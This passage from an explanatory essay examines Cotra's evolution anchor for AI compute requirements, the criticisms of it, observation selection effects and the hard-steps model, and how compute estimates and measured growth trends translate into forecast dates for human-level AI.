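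Forecasters also can't infer from the match between an H100's speed and the estimate for the brain how to write the software, or how much computation training it would take. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s whether it is running a language model, forecasting the weather or multiplying random numbers. If no existing program on a single H100 can do everything a person can, it may be that the estimate for the brain is too low, that the chip has too little memory, or that nobody has found the right program yet. The FLOP/s figure is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster can't use it to decide between them.

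## Counting evolution as a computer search

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, and programmers can imitate its method. In evolutionary search, a programmer makes many varied copies of a program, tests them, keeps the best, varies those, and repeats this for many generations. If natural selection was a search of this kind, the amount of computation it involved might indicate how much a similar search would need on a computer. Cotra made this one of the estimates in her 2020 report and called it the evolution anchor.

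### Why worms dominate the total

Cotra multiplied two numbers:

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × FLOP/s of all nervous systems alive at one time

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

She based the second number on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Estimates of how many are alive at any time range from 10^20 to 10^22, and she used 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, a little over one operation per synapse per second.

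10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

On these figures, a human brain does about 100 billion times as much computation as a worm's, but there are about 140 billion worms for every living person, so worms do more computation in total. The gap was wider in the past because there were fewer people. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the human population before farming at under ten million.

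| Animals alive at one time | Number | FLOP/s each | FLOP/s together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| People today | 7 × 10^9 | 10^15 | 7 × 10^24 |
| People before farming | under 10^7 | 10^15 | under 10^22 |

Cotra reasoned that tiny animals have probably been about this numerous throughout the period, while the human population reached the billions only recently. She therefore treated the "average ancestor" as something like a nematode.

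Cotra's total leaves out all animals except nematodes. How much this matters depends more on the FLOP/s assumed per neuron than on the number of animals. Shulman and Bostrom counted insects instead. If each of the roughly 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5, a deliberately high estimate), insects would have 10^24 neurons. The nematodes, at 302 each, have 3 × 10^23. Cotra allows about 33 FLOP/s per nematode neuron, and at that rate adding insects would only raise her total about fourfold. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's figure for an extremely simple neuron model, insects alone would bring the total to 10^43 FLOP.

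### Three different totals

Yudkowsky uses 10^43 for the computation done by evolution, and *Biological Anchors* gives the same number for Cotra's anchor, but her report gives 10^41. Her inputs don't produce 10^43, although the insect calculation shows that different inputs easily could.

A third figure, 10^45, comes from a different calculation by Erdil. It appears in a review of criticisms of the anchor by Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which began as a part-time mentorship project in 2023. Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. He divided this by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at three degrees above absolute zero, and got 10^47 erasures a year. Then he made four deductions:

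- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is about 100 times hotter than that
- two to three because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real physical systems are far less efficient than the minimum
- two to three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution

This gives 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year, depending on which ends of the ranges one picks. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

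Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy a human brain, or a whole human body, uses per FLOP. They got upper limits of about 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the limits must depend heavily on their other inputs. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, far more than either limit. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the conversion "might be fundamentally flawed", and they posted their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum during a week set aside for unpolished drafts.

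Shulman and Bostrom estimated a rate, so their figures can't be compared directly with the other three estimates, which are totals. They calculated that a computer would have to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year. Their low end seems to contain an error, since the inputs they state (10^25 neurons, at one FLOP/s each in the least demanding model) multiply out to 10^34 FLOP/s. Over the year-long run, the corrected range comes to between 3 × 10^41 and about 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is near the bottom of this range because she assigned so little computation to each neuron.

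### Selection for everything else

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't help. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection acts on traits unrelated to thinking, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and that the same lethal mutations keep recurring because there is no record of past failures. A programmer could avoid all this by selecting candidates with a graded series of intelligence tests.

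Shorter tests would also reduce the compute needed. Suppose each of Cotra's worms lives for about ten days, or 10^6 seconds. Her total then represents 10^31 lives at 10^10 FLOP each. If a programmer could rank two worms after a thousandth of a lifetime, the same number of trials would take 10^38 FLOP. Smaller populations could bring similar reductions, because natural population sizes reflect how much food there was, not how many candidates a search needs.

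Shulman and Bostrom expect the savings to be large but can't say whether they will be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The 10^41 figure gives a forecaster little help in choosing among those numbers.

Cotra's sum also includes nematodes, which have been our distant cousins, not our ancestors, for almost the whole period. Both lines descend from the last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. If she had counted only the human line, the total would be 10^38, assuming that our ancestors at any one time did as much computation as ten million human brains. The ten million is a guess, since earlier ancestors had smaller brains but probably larger populations.

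There is a case for counting the lineages that didn't lead to intelligence. A programmer rerunning evolution wouldn't know in advance which lineage would succeed, and the others would supply its food, predators and competitors. But this justifies simulating the other lineages only until it becomes clear that they won't lead to intelligence. After the first hundred million years or so, a programmer could reasonably stop using most of the available computation to simulate worms.

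Cotra knew of several of these savings but kept her central estimate at 10^41 because she thought she might also have missed computation that would raise it. For example, neurons had precursors, and for animals with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She called leaving the figure alone an easy fudge. To reflect the possible savings, she spread her probabilities more widely below 10^41 than above it.

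### What a gradient adds

Biological mutation is blind, meaning that a mutation's likely effect doesn't influence whether it occurs. Modern AI training uses much more information. If a programmer used blind variation to reduce the error a network with a million adjustable numbers makes on a task, she would change some of the numbers at random, run the network again, and learn only whether the changes helped overall. To find out how each number affects the error, she would have to change them slightly, one at a time, and run the network a million times.

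Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each of the million numbers from one run forwards through the network and one calculation backwards, which together take about as much computation as three ordinary runs. It then adjusts every number at once. Its advantage over blind search grows with the size of the network. In practice the advantage is smaller than a million to three, because a blind search doesn't need to measure every effect separately, and because sexual reproduction lets a population try many mutations in new combinations.

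The method works only if the programmer can calculate how a small change to each number alters the error, and an animal's death provides no formula for that. People also have to choose the network's layout and learning rule, mostly by hand or by trial and error, and evolution had to find the equivalents of both. Jennifer Lin, whose criticisms Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thinks that evolution searched a much larger range of designs than AI researchers had in 2020. For instance, brains contain loops between regions, and their wiring changes during life. She didn't estimate how much extra computation the larger search would need.

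Cotra's report gives one indication of how much computation gradient descent might save compared with evolutionary search. Her highest estimate for training an ordinary neural network is 10^38 FLOP, a thousandth of the evolution anchor. It assumes that the network must learn from long tasks, each involving about a year of experience. Yudkowsky puts the saving from gradient descent at ten orders of magnitude. Neither number comes from a measurement, and it is hard to see what measurement could settle the matter, since nobody has evolved a mind on a computer by blind variation.

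Ahuja and Schmidt offer a comparison as evidence against the assumption that engineers are no more efficient than natural selection. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The nematode population in Cotra's estimate performs that much computation in about two seconds. If a given amount of computation produced the same progress in both cases, GPT-4 should have been no more capable than what two seconds of nematode evolution can produce. Most of the nematodes' neural computation keeps them alive, whereas nearly all of GPT-4's training computation went into adjusting the model.

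### Someone has to simulate the world

Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate those things too. Simulating bodies, weather and soil would take computing power that natural evolution did not need. DeepMind's Go programs are a very small example, since training them required keeping track of the board as well as running the network.

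Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate the environment, and thought it would probably never account for most of the total. She noted that the environment takes almost no computation for a model that learns from text or pictures, and that running a video game takes about as much as running the model that plays it. But a model that learns from text isn't repeating evolution, so her first example applies to a different way of developing AI.

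Sempere suggested a range from about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the rate for the video game Minecraft, to the rate for models of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such hardware for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an atmospheric model, both of which are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

These sums cover one shared world in very little detail. One copy of Minecraft serves a few players, and there are 10^21 worms. If each worm needed its own copy, the worlds would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, and the total over 10^16 seconds would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly all of it for simulating the environments. A reader of Sempere's post proposed an intermediate budget of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half of what the brains use, spread over the Earth's surface. Each plot of ten metres by ten would get about 10^12 FLOP/s, comparable to a good graphics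 card, which he thought was probably enough. Divided among the worms, the same budget allows 4,000 FLOP/s each, which is too little to simulate much of a worm's body and the soil it pushes through.

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed a far more detailed simulation, down to molecules. He allowed one FLOP per atom per second for the atoms in 10^10 people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and its surroundings, and reached about 10^60 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism would help, because they expect intelligence to evolve more efficiently in an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning than in a copy of nature. Using robots would avoid the need to simulate the world, but robots operate in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

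Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest simulated world that could produce intelligence. They couldn't decide how detailed or large it should be, or which stretches of prehistory they could skip. They also noticed that simplifying the world to save computation changes the question. Cotra's figure is based on a process that did produce intelligence once, but a programmer who shrinks the planet and cuts out the quiet periods has to guess what would be enough.

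### Our planet is not a random sample

A rerun of evolution might also fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom show that evolution's success on Earth, the only case we can examine, doesn't tell us how reliably it produces intelligence. They compare two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution succeeded there, because the planets where it failed have nobody to look. This is called an observation selection effect.

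Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main rules with a thought experiment. A fair coin toss determines whether ten or a thousand people exist, each in a numbered room. You then learn that your room is among the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If there are ten people, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If there are a thousand, the chance was 1%. The probability that there are only ten people is therefore 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence also favours possibilities in which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, this makes a thousand people 100 times more likely than ten. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

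If you count yourself among evolved intelligent beings, the first rule doesn't favour either view of how easily intelligence evolves, because all such beings find that it evolved in their past, whether it is common or rare. The second rule strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Starting from even odds, it makes that view about 10^1000 times more likely than the view that intelligence is hard to evolve. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard view by a trillion trillion to one, the easy view would still be far more likely under this rule.

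Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation, which is a reason to be wary of the rule. The rule also leads to certainty that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we initially give that any chance at all. Someone who accepts these conclusions can dismiss the worry about luck, but everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

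### Octopuses, crows and locks

The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires. So if an ability also appeared in animals outside the human line, it probably wasn't a fluke, at least once its shared foundations were in place.

Octopuses have large nervous systems and can remember, use tools and communicate by sight, although the ancestor they share with us had only an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the non-human great apes in intelligence. Complex learning therefore evolved several times, which counts against the idea that evolving brains like these from simple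 nervous systems took extraordinary luck.

This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems or the final step to human-level intelligence. Nervous systems like ours were already present in the common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat them as having evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. No second species has reached the human level, though that may not mean much, since the first species to get there might take over the niche and drive its rivals extinct, as people have done. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution couldn't have scaled up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can beat any person without being a step towards general intelligence.

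Timing provides a second kind of evidence. Suppose intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the Earth's whole habitable period. The Earth is roughly four-fifths of the way through that period. On planets that do complete n such steps in time, the chance of finishing as early as we did is:

(4/5)^n

For seven steps this is 21%, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is around two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one probably occurred in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

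The method can limit the number of hard steps but reveals almost nothing about how hard each was. Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the people who succeeded, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken perhaps 20 minutes. Similarly, observers on a planet with four hard steps can't tell from the timing whether the odds of completing them were one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

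Whether a programmer could reproduce the evolution of intelligence depends partly on which step required luck. If it was the origin of cells, the search can skip that step by starting from artificial neurons. If early neurons had some rare property that current models of them lack, the program could simulate the full billion years and produce nothing more intelligent than a worm.

### How much luck would add to the bill

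If evolution produces intelligence on one planet in a million, a programmer who reruns evolution from scratch each time will need about a million attempts, which raises the anchor from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. If the odds were one in 10^1000, the search would require far too much computation to be feasible.

One long simulation run can do better than many short ones. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available, while that chance is small. A simulated planet also doesn't have to become uninhabitable when its sun expands. In the median case of a model by Hanson, a civilisation that expands through space arises on only one planet in 10^20, after about six hard steps. Making the run 10^(20/6), or about 2,000, times longer would compensate for those odds. With three hard steps, the factor would be about five million.

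Erdil combined Hanson's model with the same observation about long runs and concluded that luck probably adds no more than six orders of magnitude. He also argued that it may add nothing, because the model puts the last hard step around 300 million years ago and he thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last ten million years. This second argument works only if a programmer can start from something as good as an early ape's brain.

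Ahuja and Schmidt's review collects these effects in one place:

| Criticism | Source | Effect on the anchor of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for the environment | Sempere | Adds 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 or more, so no visible change |
| No allowance for the environment, bodies or a way to connect them to brains | Lin | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| No simulation of molecules | Meandering Moose | 10^60 |
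| Energy is a better basis than neurons | Erdil | 10^45 |
| Human evolution may have been lucky | Erdil | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Evolution searched more designs | Lin | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| Evolutionary search is inefficient | Marius Hobbhahn | Lower; he would reduce the anchor's weight to 3% |

Nearly all the numbers raise the estimate, because the criticisms that raise it are the ones people have found easier to quantify. The savings from better selection and from gradients may be larger than everything in the table except the molecular simulation, but nobody has a good way to calculate them.

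### Whether 10^41 is at least an upper bound

Given a conversion factor for a worm's synapse, Cotra's arithmetic could validly measure how much computation nervous systems have performed since they first appeared, probably to within several orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish this from the computation people would need to produce intelligence by a method resembling evolution, and point out that the critics often conflate the two. Forecasting AI depends on a third quantity, the computation needed to produce intelligence by any method at all.

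Defenders such as Karnofsky don't need neuron speed, transistor speed and evolutionary search to be equivalent, because they use biological figures as soft upper bounds. They usually reason that if evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, people could do it with the same amount, if only by copying evolution. This assumes that simulating the environment takes little compute and that our planet was fairly typical. If each simulated worm needs its own detailed virtual world, or if intelligence arises once in a million attempts, copying evolution would take far more than 10^41 FLOP. Each of the worm's synapses may also need more than one operation per second.

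Even a computer with enough capacity could take too long. In a simulation that updates each neuron 1,000 times per second, every update depends on the one before, so 10^16 seconds of evolution requires 10^19 sequential steps. At one step per nanosecond, this would take about 300 years, no matter how many processors shared the work. At 1,000 clock cycles per step, the number Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a spike, it would take 300,000 years. A programmer would have to simulate a shorter history, and so rely on the savings described above instead of the precedent of evolution.

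The bound therefore fails as a guarantee. Cotra didn't offer it as one, and put the chance that 2020 techniques would need more compute than the evolution anchor at about 10%. It is much easier to believe the looser claim that some method would work with less than 10^41 FLOP, because gradient descent is much better than blind mutation at adjusting large networks and programmers can select directly for what they want. But those reasons concern engineering, and would be just as strong if there had been a thousand times fewer nematodes, even though the supposed bound would then have been 10^38 FLOP.

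Evolution can also support optimism about AI without any count of operations. Moravec argued in the 1970s that intelligent animals should give engineers confidence, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavy machines might fly. Shulman and Bostrom treat this as a separate argument. It doesn't depend on how much computation it would take to simulate worms and their environments, but it still requires that intelligence wasn't a fluke. It also needs a premise about how good people are at solving problems that natural selection has solved, which they say must be supported by evidence from outside evolution. Birds showed that flight was possible, but an estimate of how much animals had flown would not have helped anyone predict the year of the first aeroplane.

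## Turning a computing requirement into a date

Counting the spikes in a brain or the worms in evolutionary history gives a forecaster an estimate of the computing required. To turn that estimate into a year, she also has to predict how much computing developers will be able to afford and how well they will be able to use it.

### A rising line and a falling one

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says the timing of human-level AI depends on three factors:

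1. the computing power available at each date
2. what people know at each date about building AI
3. the computing power they would need at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot available computing power because its past growth looks steady. Knowledge is much harder to plot, since the obvious measure, the number of published papers, can rise without researchers learning more. Yudkowsky thinks that we know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of knowledge requires, and that ignorance of any one factor is enough to ruin the forecast.

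Human-level AI becomes possible when the falling computing requirement meets the rising amount of computing that people can afford. A forecaster who knows only these directions can be confident that the two will meet, but can't say when. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

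The crossing point is easy to calculate if both lines are regular. Let A be the largest training run that developers can afford today and R the computation they would need with today's methods. If A grows by a factor of a each year and R shrinks by a factor of b, then:

years until the lines cross = log(R ÷ A) ÷ log(a × b)

The product a × b is the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts a gain in efficiency as if it were extra hardware. The formula replaces everything Yudkowsky says we don't know about knowledge and its effects with the single number b. That is reasonable only if new knowledge lowers the computing requirement by a steady percentage each year.

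Suppose, hypothetically, that the requirement is 10^12 times the computing developers can afford, and that affordable computing grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. Hardware alone would close the gap in 21.6 years. Now suppose that a single discovery will cut the requirement by a factor of a million. If researchers make it within the first 10.8 years, AI arrives at 10.8 years, when hardware has covered the other six orders of magnitude. If they make it in year 15, AI arrives in year 15. Anywhere between 10.8 and 21.6 years, the arrival date depends on when the discovery is made, so even a perfect hardware forecast and a perfect measurement of the brain could not narrow that range.

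### How Cotra filled in the numbers

Cotra's 2020 report is the fullest attempt to quantify both lines. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and treated later improvements as reductions in that amount.

Ajeya Cotra's main estimates start from the brain. She assumed that a neural network able to match it would run at 10^16 FLOP/s. This is ten times the common estimate for the brain itself, to allow for engineers designing less efficient networks than evolution did. She gave the network about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or about 33 operations per parameter per second. She estimated that it would need about 10^13 training examples, based on how data requirements grow with size in existing networks.

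The cost also depends on how long each example lasts, meaning how long the network has to act before it can tell whether it did well. A network that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once. One that learns to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. In simplified form:

training compute = 10^16 FLOP/s × seconds per example × 10^13 examples

One-second examples give 10^29 FLOP, examples of about three hours give 10^33, and year-long examples give 3 × 10^36. The formula only approximates Cotra's model, which gives 10^38 for year-long tasks. She didn't know which length was right, so she made three versions of the estimate and combined them with three other estimates. The weights below are from Alexander's *Biological Anchors*.

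| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one brain computes while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^29 to 10^31 (simplified formula) | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of hours to days | about 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
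| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% is for the possibility that 2020 methods would need even more computation than the evolution anchor.

For the rising line, Cotra expected developers to spend a billion dollars on the largest training run of 2025 and to double that every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, which puts that year's largest run at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement for most anchors every two to three years, with a limit on the total reduction.

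To get the probability for a given year, she estimated the largest training run developers could afford by then and added up the probabilities of all the computing requirements below it. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The yearly growth she expected from 2025 follows from the halving and doubling times, taking two and a half years for algorithms:

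1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (price) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5

This rate holds until spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

### What the trends turned out to be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computation used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses the group's data to check the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson. Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Alexander took his numbers from a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox.

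Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to multiply effective compute by 1.3 a year, but which multiplied it by 3.0.

Alexander uses 3.6 both for the yearly growth in effective compute that the forecasters expected and for the yearly growth in raw compute that Epoch measured (3.6 × 3.0 gives roughly 10.7). The figure is too high for the growth Cotra expected over the whole period. Alexander puts human-level AI twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, it would cover that distance by 2042, ten years before her median date. Covering it by 2052 requires average growth of only 2.4 times a year. Crox gives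 2.5 for Davidson's original model and about 12 for the measured growth, so the forecasters' error was probably larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much training computation later networks needed to classify images as well as AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved at a similar pace for 21 years. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

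Cotra then lengthened the halving time, for reasons that seemed sensible. The studies covered narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody could directly measure the computation needed to train a transformative AI, so any reductions would have to come from work on other tasks. Such a system might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement.

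Alexander thinks the choice of task instead led her to underestimate algorithmic progress. Later research found that the apparent speed of this progress can differ tenfold depending on how difficult the task is. Matching AlexNet had become easy, with few savings left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had many. Lengthening the halving time was therefore only part of the problem. If she had kept the original study's 16 months, her trends from 2025 would have multiplied effective compute by 3.1 a year instead of 2.5, and growth of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 24 years instead of 30. With the measured rate for algorithms and her other figures unchanged, it would have taken 16 years.

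Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three:

| Estimate | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 7½ months | about 3 times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 6 months | about 4 times |

Combined with raw growth of 3.6 times a year, the lowest estimate implies that twelve orders of magnitude would take 11.9 years, and the highest implies 10.4. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three estimates measure different things. Epoch looked at the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues looked at the falling price of openly available models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Amodei described his number as a guess.

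Cotra also left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training their leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This can't continue for long, because there are economic reasons not to train one model for more than about nine months, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once training runs stop getting longer, total growth falls from a factor of 10.7 a year to about 7.6, and the twelve orders of magnitude take 13.6 years instead of 11.7. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but the supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs has. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's trends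 with the measured ones still has to decide how long the new trends will last.

### What an error in the requirement does to the date

The same formula shows how far the date moves if the biological conversion is wrong. The table gives the time needed to cover twelve orders of magnitude and the change in the date if the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude | Three orders more or less |
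|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Cotra's trends from 2025) | 30.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.6 (Alexander's figure for what she expected) | 21.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7 (measured) | 11.7 years | 2.9 years |

If the forecaster expects growth of 3.6 and gets 10.7, her date is ten years too late. Her estimate of the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to cause an equally large error. Moravec makes a similar defence in Yudkowsky's dialogue, saying that even if he has misjudged the brain by three orders of magnitude, the error amounts to only ten years of hardware progress. Yudkowsky replies that the error could be in either direction, so Moravec's date of 2010 could as easily become 2000.

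Alexander goes further and says the choice of anchor made little difference to Cotra's result. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and her estimates would barely have changed if she had kept only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days.

One reason the conversion may matter is that an error in the brain's estimated FLOP/s can grow when the estimate is turned into a training requirement. In Cotra's method, a higher FLOP/s estimate means a network with more parameters, and a larger network needs more examples. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that language models make the best use of computation when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If brain-sized networks follow the same rule, an error of three orders of magnitude in the brain's FLOP/s becomes six in the training compute. The date then moves by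 10.8 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 5.8 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

The same team recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while Cotra allowed one example for every 30 parameters. Applying their ratio to her network would raise the number of examples 600-fold, or almost three orders of magnitude, without any change to the estimate for the brain.

The length of the examples matters even more. A year is 3 × 10^7 times as long as a second, which adds about 19 years to the forecast at Cotra's growth rate and 7 at the measured one. Alexander thinks events have already ruled out the version based on seconds. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that these systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. But METR measures how long a person would need for the tasks a finished system can do, while Cotra's figure is the length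 of experience a system needs in training before it can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on every token in the main phase of its training. If it can then complete tasks lasting hours, that is some evidence that short examples are enough. Even at the measured growth rate, effective compute reached 10^29 FLOP only in about 2026, so it is too early to say that the version that needs the least compute has failed.

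An error in the requirement also shifts the date further when growth is slow. In Cotra's forecast for the years after spending reaches its ceiling, effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.8 a year, so a thousandfold increase takes almost 12 years. Forecasters can treat the conversion as a minor detail only while spending is rising much faster than the economy.

Crox's review put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, which Alexander says moves its date to 2030, but Crox also lowered the model's computing requirement. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated their effective training compute at 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more compute. From these figures Crox calculated that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36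 in Davidson's model.

| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The last row is Crox's central case, and 2030 is his overall average. In this model, correcting the requirement moved the date more than correcting the growth rates did. Crox's requirement isn't well established either, since he admits the 2.5% is hard to support with data. His requirement relies much less on biology than Cotra's, although Davidson based his six orders of magnitude partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

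All these calculations work only if the requirement, R, is finite. If the method stops improving before it reaches human level, as Yudkowsky suspected, R is infinite and no amount of growth in computing will reach it. A forecaster can assign this possibility a probability. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the method never works, she can't put more than 60% on its success by any date, however fast computing grows. She can't get the 40% from counting synapses, and it may affect her forecast more than any error in the count.

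If the date really were insensitive to the computing requirement, biological estimates would also matter less to the date. Suppose someone who knew no neuroscience had guessed in 2020 that human-level AI would take between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOP. That range gives dates from 2027 to 2037 at the measured growth rate, and from 2038 to 2063 at Cotra's rate from 2025. The two ranges of dates don't overlap, so knowing the growth rate would have helped this person more than a better estimate of the brain's computation.

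Nostalgebraist had mainly criticised Cotra's treatment of the falling price of computation, but had also mentioned her algorithmic forecast as a weak point. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered the main growth rates as single values, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. If she had given equal chances to growth of 2.5, 5 and 10.7 times a year, she would have reached twelve orders of magnitude of growth in 2050, 2037 or 2032 respectively. About a third of her probability would then have been on 2032 or earlier, whereas she gave only a 10% chance by 2031.

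### Modern Go with the methods of 2006

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is to treating new methods as a discount on computation at all, so measuring the discount more accurately would not answer it. If new methods worked that way, old methods with enough extra computation could match them. He checked this against two past systems.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses the Transformer, a network design published two years earlier. If the requirement halves every two to three years, a team using only designs older than the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. By the same reasoning, a team using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional player in 2016.

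Yudkowsky doesn't believe either result, and his case is stronger for Go. In 2006, researchers could train networks with only a few layers. In deeper networks, the corrections that training sends back from the last layer to the first either shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just starting to publish a way round this, by training the layers separately to find good starting values, but even that didn't work for a dozen layers. Sixteen times as much hardware would not have helped a team train a network like AlphaGo's, because nobody knew how. The language example is less clear, because designs from before the Transformer could already learn to predict text and improved with more computation. Twice as much computation may have been too little, but some finite amount might have been enough.

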